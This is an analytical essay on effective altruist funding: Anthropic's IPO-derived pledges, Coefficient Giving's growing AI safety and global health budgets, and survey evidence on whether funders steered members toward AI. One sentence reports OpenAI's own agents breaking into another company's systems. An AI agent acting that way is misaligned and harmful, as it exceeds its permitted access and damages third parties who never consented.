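Anthropic put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its employees take part in a donation program, in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. The seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price.

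On paper, these sums total more than $250 billion, while Ransohoff attributed $150 billion to Anthropic's founders and staff. Much of the difference is the Public Benefit Fund, which her total did not include. Little of the money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money.

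The money also won't all go to AI safety. Anthropic may use the Public Benefit Fund to pay particular groups of people directly, and has separately promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. At least one co-founder plans to donate to a government savings program for children, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### How future donors can influence a field now

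Before donors give any money, they can influence which projects other people start. Ransohoff outlined the new donors' beliefs so that readers could work out which organizations those donors would be excited to fund. According to EA Funds, she expects much of the early spending to go toward making the transition to advanced AI go well. This gives someone equally drawn to a pandemic project and an AI project a reason to choose AI. The Transformative AI Fund can then pay for the AI project's first year, partly because it expects richer donors to fund its third year.

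This kind of anticipation is harder to correct than the kind Parikh described in 2023. Open Philanthropy could tell the fund managers that they were giving its opinions too much weight, but nobody can tell a founder in 2026 what thousands of engineers will want to support in 2028. Many of the engineers don't know themselves, so people will rely on reputation and guesswork. If enough people guess that the engineers will favor AI, later donors will find many AI organizations ready for funding and few of any other kind, and their giving may then seem to confirm the guess.

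The same expectation encourages people outside AI to prepare. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, by researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank on poverty, proposes uses for the money, including a large vaccination program. According to Pollard, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, raised investment to build up its supply of the mobile phones recipients need. Expecting this money therefore pushes a field toward AI only to the extent that people think the donors care mainly about AI. The new fund is betting that they do, while GiveDirectly is betting that many of them will also care about poverty.

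### Ties between the old funder and the new money

Coefficient Giving's founders already had a stake in this wealth. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The Times expected the investment to be worth billions. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their shares into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

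Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. When he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, he wanted to end confusion about his role in its grants, which he said was especially important because of his marriage. He is no longer on the board.

These ties can't explain why Open Philanthropy became interested in AI, because it was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. They could affect how it treats AI companies now. Its founders' charitable assets include Anthropic shares, so it has more to give away when Anthropic does well, even if nobody there profits personally. Moskovitz's public statements suggest that this hasn't stopped him from criticizing the company. He has repeatedly worried that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are advancing too fast for society to control.

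Donating shares also doesn't necessarily end a founder's connection to the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes a governance plan under which the co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. Each can give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast that vote, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

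### One donor or one industry?

Optimists expect the movement to finally have many donors. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who don't all care about the same things. If one dislikes research on insects, an applicant can ask another. Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and that he had basically no idea how much it would receive because Anthropic's donors were a collection of individuals. He has also said he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Applicants can also go to the OpenAI Foundation, whose company competes fiercely with Anthropic.

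TNW, by contrast, argues that because money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly comes from shares in those companies, a fall in their value would cut the budget for oversight just when the case for it might be getting stronger. Until now, a fortune made mostly at Facebook has paid for this kind of work. Redwood Research, for example, received a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following July, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems.

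Both views can be right. For example, a charity might replace one donor who gives $1 million with ten Anthropic engineers who give $100,000 each. If every donor independently has a 10 percent chance of losing interest, the chance of losing all the money falls from one in ten to one in ten billion. But if Anthropic's shares lose half their value and the engineers give in proportion, the charity loses $500,000 no matter how many engineers the $1 million came from. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a drop of 21 percent.

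The engineers may not change their minds independently either. They work in the same place, hear many of the same arguments, and may ask the same few advisers where to give. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic's executives. If most of the engineers follow its recommendations, thousands of donors could turn down the same organizations its staff do.

How much this matters depends on what an organization does. A group that campaigns for shrimp has little reason to fear offending an AI company, so thousands of new donors would make its funding considerably safer, though a falling share price could still reduce donations. A group that wants governments to stop Anthropic from training larger models has a harder problem, because its potential donors may lose money if it succeeds. Some will give anyway, but a director who expects donors to refuse may choose a milder project, just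 as the fund managers of 2023 guessed at Open Philanthropy's wishes.

Some causes that Good Ventures left may be among the first to benefit. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, especially from midsize donors, and had already been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

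## Surveys, other donors and the order of events

If faster AI progress drew both Good Ventures and its grantees toward AI, it should also have drawn people who didn't depend on Good Ventures. Most ordinary members of the movement aren't paid with the foundation's money, and a few other large donors had their own fortunes. Both groups favored work on AI, and members' interest in it was growing years before ChatGPT. But neither group was fully independent of Good Ventures. Many members first heard the case for AI safety through programs that Good Ventures paid for, and FTX hired one of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers to run its main fund.

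### What members thought

Rethink Priorities' EA Survey asks members "how much you think each of these causes should be prioritized," and respondents pick one of five answers, from no resources to top priority. Some surveys also ask people to divide the movement's resources among causes by percentage.

In 2015, the first year of the survey, global health and poverty was clearly ahead of other causes. The table shows more recent results for AI and includes two small surveys of the movement's leaders.

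| Survey | Respondents | Support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members, November–December 2022 | About 3,000 | Rated roughly level with global poverty and biosecurity |
| Members, December 2023–January 2024 | About 600 | 23% of resources, against 30% for global health |
| Members, 2024 | About 1,850 | Top priority for 35%, against 30% for global health |
| Leaders, 2019 | 33 | About 30% of resources |
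| Leaders, 2024 | 25 | 27% of resources, against 16% for global health |

The figures for members come from Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, and Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. The rows don't form a single trend because the two kinds of question measure different things. Someone can rate every cause highly, but percentages have to add up to 100. The same problem came up in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reported a separate survey that asked how promising each cause was. A respondent could sensibly have called all of them very promising.

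ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, when that year's survey was already under way. Its release can't explain why AI's rating had been rising steadily since 2015, or much of the 2022 result. If AI progress was the common cause, members must have been responding to earlier advances, or to arguments about where those advances would lead.

The changes between 2022 and 2024 are more informative. Only AI and animal welfare gained support. Biosecurity lost some, although the capacity-building program also wanted people to work on it. Agreement with longtermism, the program's original rationale, fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. If members had simply been adopting the funder's priorities, support for biosecurity and longtermism should have risen along with support for AI. Growing alarm about AI itself explains the pattern better, though not perfectly, since Open Philanthropy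 spent more on AI than on biosecurity and was also a major funder of farm animal work.

More engaged effective altruists care more about AI. In 2022, 47 percent of those who called themselves highly engaged gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, a category that includes AI. Another 13 percent gave it only to causes such as global poverty and mental health. Among less engaged members, 26 percent gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 31 percent only to the other group. In 2024, highly engaged members would have given 39 percent of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30 percent for everyone else.

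This gap has at least three possible explanations. People who spend more time on the arguments may find them convincing. People who already care about AI may find more jobs and events to get involved in. Or people who care about malaria may drift away when the conversation keeps returning to AI. The first explanation would mean that engaged members have learned something, and the other two that the movement's institutions have influenced who becomes or stays engaged.

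### What leaders thought

*EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler 2019) lists the employers of the 33 people who responded to that year's survey. Six worked at Open Philanthropy, more than at any other organization. The survey therefore partly measured what the funder's own staff believed, and it is poor evidence of what leaders would have thought without the funder.

Readers also objected to the guest list. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum*, one critic noted that most respondents seemed to work on longtermist causes in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and worried that people would take the roughly 30 percent for AI as the whole movement's view. The organizers had not invited Rethink Charity or its associated projects, including Rethink Priorities, though they had invited the group in earlier years. They said they had looked for people who shaped the movement's overall direction, and acknowledged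 that the event skewed longtermist.

Five years later, the 25 leaders surveyed in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) wanted an average of 26.8 percent of resources to go to AI, with individual answers ranging from about 5 to 45 percent. Moss and Sleegers considered this average similar to the one in 2019. In their comparison, the share for global health rose from 10.9 to 16.2 percent and the share for farm animals rose from 9.5 to 15.2 percent.

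The survey results fit poorly with the common-cause explanation. AI advanced enormously between 2019 and 2024, yet leaders as a group did not want a larger share for it. In 2024 they leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas, and agreement with that proposal was more than a point lower on a seven-point scale than in 2023. But the 2024 organizers had chosen people with a particular focus on the movement's brand and funding, so the change in guests could account for both results. Concern about AI could also have risen among the 2019 group without the survey showing it, because many of them did not attend in 2024.

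The leaders' answers make it less likely that the pivots followed a consensus among organizations. 80,000 Hours helped to organize the 2024 survey and announced its turn to AI about two months after the results came out. Its peers had not reported a consensus for it to follow, though they may have been unwilling to report one.

### Support can rise without anyone changing their mind

Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, and 300 of them put AI first. Its funder pays for new programs that recruit 300 more people who put AI first, while 200 members who care more about poverty lose interest and leave. Now 600 of the 1,100 members put AI first, and a survey would show support rising from 30 to 55 percent even though nobody changed their mind.

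Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reported that 42 percent of respondents had switched causes since joining, and that 54 percent of those who switched had moved toward the long-term future and catastrophic risks. About 23 percent of all respondents had therefore made that move well before ChatGPT was released. However, the survey reached only people who were still involved, so it would have missed anyone who joined because of malaria and left because of AI.

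Causes also affect who joins. Elsey and Moss report that in the 2023–24 survey, 57 percent of members thought they probably would have become involved even if the movement had paid little attention to the causes that interested them at the time, but 32 percent thought they probably wouldn't have. If a third of recruits join only if their cause is represented, a funder can change the membership considerably by choosing which causes recruiting programs emphasize.

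Even a sincere change of mind doesn't rule out the funder's influence. A student may decide that AI matters most after hearing excellent arguments from 80,000 Hours, a paid organizer and a conference, all funded by the same program. To separate the funder's influence from the strength of the arguments, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare those who went through funded programs with similar people who did not. The surveys instead cover whoever answers each year, and Elsey and Moss noted that changes in who responds could explain part of the trend.

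### Do members get what they say they want?

In January 2026, a fundraiser for animal charities argued on the EA Forum that the movement was underfunding animal advocacy by its own standards. In surveys, members and leaders wanted roughly 18 to 24 percent of resources to go to animals, but about 7 percent of the money went to them.

One commenter thought the gap mostly showed how far Moskovitz and Tuna disagreed with the people surveyed, because Coefficient Giving accounted for about two-thirds of the money in the comparison. But the fundraiser pointed out that Coefficient Giving spent 9 percent of its money on farm animals in 2025, which was above the average.

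If Coefficient Giving supplies two-thirds of the money and gives 9 percent of its share to animals, and the overall figure is 7 percent, the remaining donors must give about 3 percent. If Coefficient Giving had given the 24 percent that members wanted, the overall figure would have been about 17 percent. Its choices account for most of the gap between members' preferences and actual funding, but the other donors were further from those preferences than it was.

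Another commenter noticed that AI also received a smaller share of funding than survey respondents wanted. Only global health received more, at over double the share they wanted. It already received about $185 million in 2019, or 44 percent of the total, according to an extremely rough estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). The movement's overall funding for AI has therefore lagged behind its members' interest in it, which is hard to reconcile with a funder imposing AI on reluctant members.

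The comparison is weaker evidence about movement building, because much of the global health money comes from people who give through GiveWell and have probably never filled in an EA Survey. A donor who pays for bed nets doesn't help decide what 80,000 Hours writes about. Members could want more spent on AI than donors as a whole gave, while the one program that paid for their conferences favored spending even more.

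### Did money for AI displace money for other causes?

Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, updated an older account of where the movement's money went. He combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. He removed duplicate grants, adjusted for inflation, and scaled up the incomplete figures for 2025. For example, he doubled GiveWell's 2025 total because its list of grants looked complete up to the end of June.

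At first he concluded that total funding had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI and other longtermist work were squeezing global health. Readers then found several gaps in the data:

- Open Philanthropy's database might have lacked as much as half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025, because it had not yet published some grants and would never publish others.
- GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, which was $155 million more than Rubens had estimated.
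- Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers had counted a wider set of funders and found that the total rose between 2023 and 2024, mainly because of Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund.

Rubens added new figures and said he no longer endorsed some of his first observations. The fuller data no longer showed an overall decline, and GiveWell's funding held steady, though it did not grow as fast as the rest. By the end of 2025, GiveWell had done better still, committing $418 million that year according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). This was more than twice Rubens's original estimate.

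The corrections don't establish that funding grew after 2022, because Rubens added sources for 2024 and 2025 but not for earlier years. In a reader's calculation from the original data, which is easier to interpret, global health funding fell by 9 percent between 2022 and 2024, longtermist funding by 13 percent, movement building and similar work by 21 percent, and animal welfare by 23 percent. If AI had already been taking money from everything else, the longtermist total should have risen. Global health did lose more in dollars, because it started from a much larger amount.

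Rubens also took a quick look inside the longtermist category and found more money for AI and about the same for other risks as in the previous five years. This puzzled one reader because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, had downsized massively, and two other research groups on catastrophic risks had also shrunk. Rubens replied that his breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants and left out those from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. The breakdown therefore can't show whether these groups lost money because donors other than Good Ventures had also moved toward AI.

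### Donors with their own money

Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, was worried about AI before Open Philanthropy existed. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, three years before Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mainly to work on catastrophic risks, especially AI. Tallinn devotes a larger share of his giving to AI than Good Ventures does, because Good Ventures also gives a great deal to global health.

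The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. Open Philanthropy later described it as a large funder of work on pandemics and AI risks. The Future Fund also supported general movement building, including at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That September, two months before ChatGPT came out, it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

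These two fortunes are good evidence that effective altruist work on AI would have found rich supporters without Good Ventures, but weaker evidence that the donors reached their conclusions independently. Nick Beckstead, who had started Open Philanthropy's movement-building grants, ran the Future Fund. Tallinn has a better claim to independence because his interest came first, but he learned about AI risk from the same small group of writers who later influenced Open Philanthropy.

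It would help to know what a broad organization did when most of its money came from one of these donors. The Future Fund lasted about nine months, which is too short to tell. The Centre kept its general mission while FTX was funding it, but Open Philanthropy was giving it more. Lightcone came to rely on Tallinn's fund, but it had been working on AI risk all along. The Long-Term Future Fund is the closest case, since most of its money in 2023 came from other donors and it moved toward AI anyway. However, it had never covered malaria or farm animals, so this was a smaller change than it would have been for a broad organization.

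Joint funding makes such comparisons harder. Suppose Open Philanthropy approves $100,000 for a project, Tallinn's fund then promises $40,000, and Open Philanthropy cuts its own grant to $60,000. The project still has $100,000, so Tallinn's fund has only replaced part of Open Philanthropy's money. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 reported a case like this, but later corrected the order of events and said that Open Philanthropy had broken no promise. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that once the organization has committed to a grant, it shouldn't reduce that grant by the full amount another funder offers.

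Oliver Habryka, who had helped choose grants for Tallinn's fund, described a compromise. If one funder thinks an organization should have $200,000 and an equally large funder thinks it should have $100,000, each pays half of its own figure. The organization gets $150,000, a total that reflects both donors' opinions. If the larger donor instead always adjusts its grant to reach its preferred total, it alone determines the budget, even if the organization's website lists two funders.

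### Open Philanthropy's own turn toward AI

Open Philanthropy changed its priorities in the same years as its grantees did. Its available assets fell by half and then recovered half of the loss, while the Future Fund's collapse left a large gap in funding for AI and pandemic work. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said these events had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on catastrophic risks. Both AI progress and the Future Fund's exit therefore pushed it in that direction, since the exit made Open Philanthropy's money more valuable there.

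Some of the pressure came from the community. One reader of the review estimated that Open Philanthropy spent at most $150 million a year on AI risk, less than 1 percent of what it could eventually give away, and called its plans far too conservative. An employee replied that the main obstacle was a lack of qualified staff. In its next review, Open Philanthropy cited the same difficulty and added that its earlier grants for technical AI safety had produced disappointing results.

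The largest increases came later. The table combines figures from Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the funder's announcements about GiveWell.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
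| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | About $100 million, the yearly average of a 2023 commitment | $1 billion |

Berger explained that better AI models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, so by early 2025 the research was short of money and talent rather than good ideas. He had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, but it had not. The head of the AI and biosecurity work said her forecasts had shortened because of AI agents that write software, the AI companies' rapid revenue growth, and her own daily use of the models. These reasons are specific, and outsiders could see much of the same evidence, so they support a common cause for the funder's decisions in 2025 and 2026 better than anything in the surveys.

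As its budget grew, the funder also became more willing to tell grantees what it wanted. Coefficient Giving wrote that its staff encourage strong AI grantees to propose bigger plans, and that it helps create organizations it thinks should exist. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch, more than double its support in the previous four years. These are direct requests to do more AI work, but they went to organizations that already worked on AI. Berger warned against slotting grantees into the funder's own vision "almost like subcontractors."

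### A billion dollars for GiveWell

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). It expected them to make up a little over 10 percent of its giving that year, according to GiveWell (2025). Seven months later, it raised the commitment to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

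Coefficient Giving sped up its global health spending mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. If many donors will be paying for vaccines in 2028, the cheapest opportunities will be gone by then, so a dollar can save more lives now. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums. A secondary reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner was that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid.

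Coefficient Giving also lowered its standard for global health grants. Previously, a dollar had to do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. Now it has to do as much good as giving that person $1,000, which for a health program means saving a year of healthy life for $100.

A funder gradually abandoning other causes for AI would not have done this. Biosecurity, farm animal welfare and the rest of global health were growing too. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving offered up to $50 million or more to people starting new funds for neglected health problems, and said it wanted the field to depend less on any single funder, "including us." It called the July increase a one-off surge and warned that the future money behind it might not arrive, but the additional commitments Reid described in November have extended the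 higher level of support through 2028.

The increase doesn't show that other causes were equally well funded when the pivots happened. Open Philanthropy only lowered its standard for global health projects back to the level of 2022 and 2023, so the standard was higher in between, when 80,000 Hours was making its decision. The new money also goes mostly to delivering health programs, such as adding iron to wheat flour in India at about 17 cents per person reached. A careers organization that wants to advise people on every cause can't apply for any of the new money.

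### The order of events

The table puts the main changes side by side.

| Period | AI and outside events | The funder | Members and organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Early language models | Begins funding AI risk, then movement building | 80,000 Hours ranks AI first in 2016; members' support for AI rises |
| 2020 to mid-2022 | GPT-3 | Puts AI safety recruiting at the top of its wish list | Support for most causes peaks in 2020, but AI keeps rising |
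| Late 2022 | FTX collapses; ChatGPT comes out | Becomes the only very large donor | AI is roughly level with global poverty |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Expands its catastrophic-risk work | Rethink Priorities turns its AI department into a think tank |
| 2024 | First reasoning models | Good Ventures leaves several areas in June | The Centre recommits to its general mission in August |
| 2025 | Agents that write software | Doubles its AI safety giving | 80,000 Hours turns to AI in March; Rethink Priorities announces new AI teams in November |
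| 2026 | AI capabilities accelerate | Expects to give over $1 billion for AI safety, and the same to GiveWell's recommendations | EA Funds replaces its long-term fund with an AI fund in August |

The funder stated its interest in AI before any of the pivots but did not greatly increase its AI spending until later. When 80,000 Hours announced its decision in March 2025, Open Philanthropy was only just admitting that it had been too slow. 80,000 Hours was not responding to that increase, although it could have guessed from the funder's earlier statements that more money was coming. EA Funds had much less need to guess, because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in the same month that EA Funds announced its AI fund.

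The AI column is less useful than it looks for identifying what prompted a decision. By 2024, companies were releasing notable models every few months, so almost any decision would have come soon after a release. 80,000 Hours announced its pivot 28 months after ChatGPT and six months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and someone could attribute the pivot to either one.

The years 2022 to 2024 are more revealing because money and AI progress moved in opposite directions. FTX's money disappeared and longtermist funding fell by 13 percent in Rubens's original data, while AI models improved rapidly. Members' support for AI kept rising, which favors the common-cause explanation. But the effects of money can take a while to appear, and some respondents to the 2024 survey had joined through programs that FTX and Open Philanthropy funded during the 2022 boom.
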